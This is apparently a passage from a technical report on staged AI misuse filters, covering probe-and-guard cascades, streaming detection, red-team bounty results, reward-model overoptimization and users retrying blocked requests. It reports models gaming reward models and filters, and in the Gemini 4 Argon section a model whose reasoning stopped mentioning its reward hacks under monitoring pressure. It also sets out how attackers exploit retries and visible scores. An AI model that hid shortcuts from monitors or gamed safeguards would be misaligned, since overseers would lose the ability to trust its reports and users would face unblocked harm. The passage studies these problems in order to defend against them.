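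The engineer who tunes the classifier shouldn't be the only one to choose the relative weights of false blocks and misses. False blocks hurt users, while a miss may hurt people who have never used the product. *CORA* lets users set the harm budget, which is reasonable when an agent's mistakes mostly affect the phone's owner. This would make no sense for weapons instructions, where the people responsible for the usage policy should set the weights with advice from experts on the harm.

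*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps its rules for turning scores into verdicts in a written specification, separate from the scoring model. Its maintainers can therefore revise the thresholds for a category without changing how annotators score answers.

Policy staff can judge examples, even though they may find it hard to judge whether 0.01 or 0.001 is the right threshold. The developer can label a sample of outputs that scored just above the current threshold and show the staff the results. If 1 in 100 is a violation, the threshold implies that a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false block. The staff can then say whether they would accept 99 wrongly blocked answers to stop one violation of that kind.

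## Screening in stages while the model is writing

A guard model that checks every exchange spends nearly all its compute on exchanges that a much smaller scorer could have cleared. A cascade avoids most of this compute by using a small scorer to screen all the traffic and escalate only a few percent of it to a more accurate classifier. The small scorer usually has to work while the language model is still writing, which makes it harder to train.

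### What a cascade saves and what it loses

Cunningham and colleagues, in their earlier study of probes, give the cost of a two-stage filter as

cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* × cost of stage 2

where *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the bill. In a cascade that the team later built from two guard models, the first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second guard on everything costs 1, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and more than three quarters of that goes to the first stage.

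Any further reduction in compute therefore has to come from the first stage, and a probe uses almost none. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. If a probe screens all traffic first and escalates 5.5% of it, the total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055.

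The saving comes with lower recall, because the second stage never checks what the first stage releases. If the first stage escalates 98% of violations and the second catches 95% of those, the filter catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of all violations.

| Violations that the first stage escalates | Violations that the filter catches, if stage 2 catches 95% of those |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 98% | 93.1% |
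| 90% | 85.5% |
| 70% | 66.5% |

The first threshold must therefore be loose. Loosening it mostly adds compute, since the second stage releases nearly all the harmless exchanges it receives. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of permitted exchanges, the second can flag 1.8% of the ones it receives and still keep the filter's false-positive rate at 0.1%. For the cascade of two guard models, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. They set the second threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if that stage ran alone.

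The 95% in this calculation is the second stage's recall on escalated violations, which may differ from its recall on all violations. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of violations and the second, running alone, would miss 5%. If the second stage would also miss everything the first misses, the cascade catches 95%. If their misses don't overlap, it catches 93%. Shared misses are most harmful under a veto rule but do no extra harm in a cascade. A developer choosing a first stage should therefore count the violations it releases that the second stage would have caught.

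Escalation also changes the mix of traffic that reaches the second stage. In a million exchanges with 100 violations, this first stage would pass on about 55,000 exchanges, including 98 violations, which raises the prevalence from 0.01% to 0.18%. The permitted exchanges it passes on are the ones that already looked suspicious. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities from the second stage should therefore fit them on escalated exchanges.

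The simplest cascade discards the first score once the second stage takes over. Cunningham and colleagues suggested two alternatives: use the first score in the final decision as well, or let the first stage settle clear cases in both directions. Anthropic's production filter does the former. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests the latter on prompts about cyberattacks, with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score:

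| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| τ₁ or below | Release |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | A prompted language model decides |
| τ₂ or above | Block |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. If the filter blocks automatically, the probe's false positives above the upper threshold affect users without a second check, so that threshold has to be as strict as it would be for a probe working alone.

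### Scoring an unfinished answer

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it, so the filter has to keep scoring the text and stop the answer at the first flag. Each token adds another chance of a false flag. If every token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false flag, a 1,000-token answer would have a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked. Neighbouring tokens get similar scores, so there are fewer independent chances than tokens, but the error rate per token still has to be far below the target for whole answers.

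The training labels cause a second problem, because each label covers an entire exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 500 harmless tokens, and then one turns harmful. The probe receives identical activations with opposite labels over the shared opening. The usual log loss is lowest when the probe gives each of those tokens a 0.5 probability of harm, although they are all harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first averaged the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens:

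*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the logits over a window of recent tokens prevents one odd token from blocking an answer. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the average is −3, a probability of about 5%. If all sixteen have a logit of 3, the probability is 95%. Averaging delays detection slightly. When the logits jump from −4 to 3, the average takes ten tokens to rise above zero. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows let more attacks through.

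The second change was to the loss. At each position, the log loss ℓ compares the prediction with the exchange's label *y*, and a weight *w*ₜ determines how much that position counts:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ))

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions *s*, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. A very large τ would weight all positions almost equally.

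Take an exchange with 100 scored positions, of which 90 have a smoothed logit of −4 and 10 have a smoothed logit of 3.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 0.32 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, these are good predictions, since the probe gave low scores to the harmless opening and high scores to the harmful passage. Equal weights would penalize the probe heavily for the 90 low scores, while exponential weights nearly ignore them. If the exchange is harmless, the ten high scores would have blocked a permitted answer, and exponential weights make the penalty for that error more than nine times as large. Weighting by the logit's absolute value wouldn't work, because confident "harmless" scores in the opening would count heavily again.

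In use, the filter replaces the 16-token window with a running average:

*e*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁

The running average is more practical than a window because it stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. A smaller α gives more weight to older scores. With α = 2/17, or about 0.12, the weighted average age of the scores is the same as in a 16-token window.

Each of the two training changes, tested separately, reduced the number of attacks that got past the probe, and the two together reduced it most. The team also tried training on the highest probability so far, which matches how a filter that stops at the first flag behaves. This did worse, possibly because each example then corrects the probe at only one position. Labels from a larger classifier worked about as well as those from the team's synthetic data, and a quarter of the training exchanges was enough.

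Those tests cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how much harder long inputs can be. It trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code. The ordinary prompts in that test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
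|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Probe, highest running average with α = 0.5 | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Probe, average with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe, highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Dilution makes the plain average nearly useless here. The highest running average finds the attacks, but an ordinary prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false flag, and α = 0.5 smooths over only the last few tokens. The ten-token windows were the best compromise among these probes. Their 1.2% false-positive rate is still twelve times the usual 0.1% limit, though Google chose the thresholds to minimize a weighted error rather than to meet that limit. Training directly on long prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

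Another difficulty with stopping an answer midway is that the user may already have read the harmful part. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### The production filter of January 2026

In Anthropic's production version, a probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the filter combines the two logits:

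*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(guard)

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the guard gives −2, the result is 0.75. The guard can outweigh a high probe logit, but only with a strongly negative logit.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this filter in shadow mode from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000, and the whole filter flagged about 500. The second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it. If one query in 10,000 was a violation, at most 100 of the 500 flags were correct, a precision of 20% or less.

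Anthropic estimates the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for its first system. The percentage would be higher for a smaller main model, because the guard would use the same amount of compute.

The team compared this filter with three earlier ones. The "last generation" is their own version of Anthropic's first system, with one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

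| System | Relative compute | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for prompt and output | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The compute savings are the most convincing part of the comparison. The drop from 27.8 to 3.5 is eightfold, as the formula for compute predicts. Staging accounts for less of the two-guard cascade's savings than it appears to in the table, because the newer second-stage model and its more efficient software cut compute by a factor of three on their own. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

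The newest filter compares less well on refusal rates. Anthropic describes its 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop from the team's previous version, which refused 0.073%, is only about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused fewer queries than the newest filter. Cunningham and colleagues present that cascade as the production system in their abstract for the ICLR conference, with the probes as a further experiment. The rates come from different models and periods, so small differences between them mean little.

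### Why the prompt and the output belong together

The second system in the table replaced two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, because a violation may lie in the connection between the prompt and the answer, as in the "food flavorings" attack. Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary prompt classifier, without special training, and had it keep reading as the model wrote. The single classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the outputs.

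Reading the prompt can also cause false positives, as it did for several guards in Lek and colleagues' test. But in production, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, possibly because a single classifier now makes the decision, whereas previously either of two could block an exchange.

### How much the red-team results show

The vulnerability rates in the table fall from row to row, but each is based on very few cases. The intervals below treat every query as an independent attempt with a small chance of success.

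| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | 95% interval per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier for prompt and output | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two guard models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. If the last-generation and newest filters were equally easy to break, the newest would have had at most one of the two filters' 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. These data are not enough to rank the three newer systems.

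Together, those three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the last-generation rate. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4% of the time. All three read the prompt and output together, so this is moderate evidence that doing so helps. Red-teamers send many similar queries while developing one attack, so the queries aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger than these calculations imply.

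The tests also used different models. The last-generation filter protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the newest protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model they protect, but better safety training in a newer model could still account for some of the improvement.

For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000 and shifted the rewards towards attacks that work on many questions. It also gave participants sample questions and grading rubrics, which should have made their work easier. But participants no longer used up credits with each query. If this led them to send more queries per idea, the rate per query would fall even if the filter were no stronger.

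The time taken to find vulnerabilities is also inconclusive. Finding one took an average of 33 hours for the cascade of two guards, less than for the single exchange classifier, and 30 hours for the only one found in the newest filter. No bounty participant found a universal attack, one that gets the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail, on either the cascade or the newest filter. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal attacks on the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A low count of vulnerabilities from a bounty program therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack by a more capable team.

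### Staged filters at other developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two staged systems for the company's strongest model. The first covers higher-risk uses and works during generation. Classifiers read the model's activations, and if these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. It then blocks or resumes the answer. Because of the pause, a false alarm at the first stage delays the answer instead of causing a refusal, and the user doesn't receive more of a harmful answer while the check runs. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and it trains a separate set for each model.

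The second system scans every conversation. In its first stage, several classifiers, some of them based on activations, check only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A flag from any one of them sends the conversation to a slower reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies the answer by category of threat, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

A topic is probably easier to recognize than a violation, so a first stage that screens for topics can have high recall with a simple classifier. But it also sends a virologist's ordinary work to the second stage. Anthropic's probe screens for harmful exchanges directly and can release more of that work immediately, at the risk of releasing violations it misses.

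In an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These figures combine the filter with the model's own refusals, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. OpenAI told users in *Path to Astra* (2026) to expect its checks to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

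The probe research informed the misuse filters that now run in Google's public Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers only prompts and leaves probes on outputs to future work. The probe used in most of its experiments missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 21%.

Anthropic still uses classifiers with its newer models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model's prompt classifiers flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the construction of cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card*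 (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, the version for general use still has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

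## How scores are gamed, by models and by users

A score can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still mislead someone who uses it to choose among them. The output with the best score is likely to be good, but the score is also likely to overrate it. This affects developers who keep the best-scoring of several answers or train a model to score well. It also affects filters whose users reword a blocked request until an answer gets through.

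### Selecting by a score selects its errors

Suppose an output has a true quality *X* and a score *s* = *X* + *Z*, where *Z* is an error unrelated to *X*. If both follow bell curves and the error averages zero, the expected quality at a given score is

E[*X* | *s*] = μ + (*s* − μ) · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

where μ is the average quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this formula for reward models. If quality and error vary equally, half of an output's lead over the average score is real and half is error.

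In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In the table, average quality is set to 0 and both variances to 1. The last column covers a rarer kind of error, in which one answer in a thousand is bad but scores higher than any ordinary answer.

| Answers sampled | Score of the best | True quality of the best | Chance of picking a rare bad answer |
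|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | almost 100% |

When errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps rising, but only half as fast as the score. The rare errors are more dangerous because they affect only 0.1% of random outputs, and so barely show up in a test on them, but usually determine which of 1,000 answers is selected.

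A filter has the same problem if the developer regenerates blocked answers. Suppose an attack turns 90% of a model's answers into violations, and the filter catches 90% of violations and never flags a permitted answer. If the system stops after the first block, 9% of attack requests lead to a released violation. One retry raises this to 16%. Retrying until an answer passes raises it to 47%, because 9 of every 19 answers that pass are violations. Returning a fixed refusal after the first block is safer.

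### Overoptimizing a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the damage that selection does when a developer optimizes a language model against a reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and treated the larger reward model's score as the true reward.

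They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the original. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: true reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

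reinforcement learning: true reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), then falls, reaching zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at about 150 answers, and choosing among 10,000 loses about a fifth of the peak gain. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

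Bell-shaped errors can't explain the fall, because under the formula for expected quality, average quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mostly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

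Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage, but the reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model reached its peak at about the same distance as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

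Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

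√min(log *M*, *K*)

They tested how the gain depends on *M* using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, choosing among as many as 8,192 answers. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%, though the fitted curves also include a constant, so the gain may grow by a different factor. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted almost as well as its square root (*R*² of 0.990 and 0.992), while growth in proportion to *M* fitted poorly (0.571). The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

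According to the theory, developers should also limit optimization so that *K* grows no faster than log *M*. For best-of-*n* sampling, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so a developer with twice as many comparisons can choose among at most about twice as many answers before further selection stops helping.

### What an ensemble of reward models can fix

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₖ of *k* models:

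mean: *r̄* = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ)/*k*

worst case: min(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ)

variance-penalized: *r̄* − λ · (average of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²)

The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The made-up example below uses λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Rewards from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
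| Bad answer that all five overrate | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Of the three rules, only the mean ranks the second answer above the good one. None of them can reject the third answer. In a filter, the worst-case rule is a veto, because the lowest reward corresponds to the highest violation score. The mean's mistake is a reason to use a veto, or at least to limit how far any one member's low score can pull down an average, when a model or a user is optimizing against the filter.

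Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final true reward by about 30% over a single reward model. When they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, the improvement reached about 75%. With these noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty on the KL divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

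Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but they disagreed about the outputs of optimized models, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. With a single reward model, the optimized model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one from five runs raised it to 90%.

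The choice of rule mattered little in these tests, and the mean was usually among the best. Rules such as the minimum require correcting for the arbitrary constant in each model's rewards, described earlier, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. A developer who takes the minimum of several off-the-shelf reward models without such a step may just be picking the model with the lowest constant.

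The ensembles also failed to prevent five habits because all their reward models scored those habits highly, which left no disagreement to penalize. Models trained to be helpful started writing lists in about half their answers, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. When the goal was quality, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers.

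*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this result. A larger ensemble leads to a model that maximizes the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but the biased reward if they share a bias. The formula for expected quality shows how much shared error can reduce quality. Suppose quality and each member's error have a variance of 1, and half of the error variance is common to all members. With one member, 50% of a high-scoring output's lead in score reflects real quality. Averaging five members raises this to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 62.5%, and no number of members can raise it above 67%.

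Ensemble members trained on the same wrong labels can make the same errors. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators agree about some answers and not others, so label errors concentrate on particular kinds of answer. Their method uses a few carefully checked labels to estimate how often the rest are wrong, then corrects the reward model's training loss. For a filter, checking the labels of borderline cases may help more than training another member on the same data.

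### Training a model against its own filter

A developer may use an existing filter's score as a training signal, so that the model learns to write outputs that pass. The score falls whether the model writes fewer violations or writes violations that the filter scores too low.

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, point out another problem. Training that only rewards outputs for passing encourages the model to write outputs just below the threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards outputs for being far from the threshold in either direction:

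reward = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

Here *u* is a reward model's helpfulness score, and *t* is the probability of "unsafe" from the guard model Llama Guard 2. Under the cost rule for thresholds, neither blocking nor releasing an output is clearly better when its score is right at the threshold.

The formula gives a blatant violation (*t* = 1) and a plainly harmless answer (*t* = 0) the same 0.5 bonus, on the assumption that the filter will block the violation. The bonus is the distance from a threshold of 0.5. A developer with a threshold of 0.909, as in the earlier example where a miss was 999 times as bad as a false block, should measure from 0.909 instead. The harmless answer would then get a bonus of 0.909 and the violation only 0.091.

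Ball and Haupt trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4.1 then graded the filtered outputs for harm, from 0 to 3, and helpfulness, from 1 to 4. Blocked outputs counted as harmless and unhelpful. The training changed the guard's scores. On jailbreaks, for example, 97% of the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, up from 87%.

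The table shows average harm before and after training with different rewards.

| Model | Before training | Helpfulness reward only | Boundary Guidance | Distance from the threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Harm fell for every model under Boundary Guidance, and helpfulness stayed about the same or rose slightly. But the Qwen models did about as well when trained on the helpfulness reward alone, so most of their improvement probably didn't come from avoiding the threshold. Gemma's results are the clearest evidence for the threshold term, because harm rose with the helpfulness reward alone and fell when the two were combined. Training only on distance from the threshold worked well for the three larger models, but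 the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything.

The judge was a different model from the guard, so these results suggest that the method lowers actual harm as well as the guard's scores. When Ball and Haupt used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 to regrade the four models trained on distance alone, harm still fell for all of them, although helpfulness fell for three. But the grades don't show whether the models wrote fewer violations or wrote more obvious ones that the filter then blocked.

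The difference matters because obvious violations can still get through. In another experiment, Ball and Haupt rewarded the models for answering unsafe prompts in more clearly unsafe ways, so that the filter could detect the violations more easily. The filter blocked 305 of the largest model's outputs instead of 33, but average harm rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because the filter still missed some unsafe outputs.

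Boundary Guidance can also reward the guard's worst mistakes. A "food flavorings" recipe that the guard rates safe with high confidence earns almost the full bonus. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk but leave open what happens when the deployed filter uses a different guard from the one used in training. Testing this would show most directly whether a model had learned to exploit one guard's errors. Each result comes from a single training run, with answers of at most 96 tokens.

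Google accidentally ran a related experiment on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. As Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning during a training run. The model was taking shortcuts known as reward hacks, which earn reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

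| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

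Once a developer trains a model against a score, that score is no longer a good measure of whether the training worked. A probe may be especially vulnerable, because training can change the activations it reads as well as the text.

### Users who try again

If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting a violation past the filter, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

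1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This gives the 63% mentioned earlier for 100 attempts at 1% each. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance to 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. The same formula gives the chance of picking a rare bad answer in best-of-*n* sampling, except that here the user does the selecting.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate a user's chance of success. A 1% average success rate could mean that every request has a 1% chance, or that 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating one randomly chosen request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. But users who learn from refusals can do better than the formula predicts.

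*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeating requests alone. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models that had safety training but no filter. For each request, they collected one answer with random sampling off, then 10,000 with it on.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
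|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If each of Olmo's answers had an independent 0.3% chance of being harmful, almost every request would have produced a harmful answer within 10,000 tries. Only 17.9% of requests did, so the risk is concentrated in some of them. Each of the others produced no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, so its chance per try is probably below 0.03%.

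Some of the answers graded as harmful may be harmless, because a search through 10,000 answers to each request finds the grading classifier's mistakes as well as the model's. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of completely safe requests. The results for Phi-4 and Olmo show that its errors can't be that common on every kind of request.

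A filter lowers these risks but doesn't remove them. If a model answers a request harmfully once in 1,000 tries and the filter has a 5% chance of missing each harmful answer, one try in 20,000 results in a violation reaching the user, on average. At a million tries a day, that would be 50 violations.

### Estimating very rare failures

Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per request. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling. They draw answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

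estimated risk = (1/*k*) · Σ (probability under the original / probability under the altered version)

The sum runs over the harmful answers among *k* samples. Suppose the altered version answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original. A sample of 500 would contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimated risk would be 0.05/500, or 0.01%. If the original model were sampled 500 times instead, the chance of seeing even one harmful answer would be only about 5%.

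In tests on harmful requests and on behaviours such as flattery, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's internals, and it can underestimate the risk if the altered version rarely writes the kind of harmful answer the original does.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings, which a user is free to try. They fit a statistical model of extreme values to the estimates for many requests and use it to predict the worst risk among new ones. The prediction applies to similar requests, not to those designed to defeat the system.

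### Why calibration doesn't cover chosen inputs

Calibration is an average over a particular mix of outputs. If 10,000 outputs from ordinary traffic score 0.001 and ten of them are violations, the score is perfectly calibrated on that traffic. A user who discovers what those ten have in common can produce hundreds more violations that also score 0.001. Conformal guarantees fail for the same reason.

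A user can learn more from a visible score than from a refusal. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if ten yes-or-no choices are all right. A user who sees only refusals needs about 500 attempts on average to find the right combination among 1,024. If the score improves with each correct choice, about ten attempts are enough. Consistent refusals also help the user, because a request that is blocked once will always be blocked and isn't worth retrying.

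Randomizing the filter's decisions makes each refusal less informative, but it also helps users who keep retrying. If the filter blocks a certain violation 90% of the time at random, a user who sends the same request 22 times has a 90% chance of getting it through at least once.

### Defences and their limits

Hiding scores is easy and takes away the most useful feedback, so a filter that blocks on its own should return the same refusal whatever the score. The user still learns whether the filter blocked the output. Hiding scores also gives little protection to a public guard model with known instructions, since anyone can run a copy and read its scores. A developer who uses such a model should add at least one private model to the ensemble.

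An ensemble member held out of a model's training can show whether the model has learned to exploit the other members. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their optimized models with two judges, and the judge that had not been trained on the reward models' preference data detected more gaming than the one that had. If the training guard's violation scores fall and the held-out guard's don't, the model has probably learned to exploit the training guard's errors.

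A held-out member stays independent only as long as nobody uses its scores to choose between models. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score is doing best-of-20 sampling. If the versions were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best score would overstate that version's quality by nearly two standard deviations. The final measurement should therefore come from a separate test set or human labels. A held-out member also can't reveal errors that it shares with the training guard.

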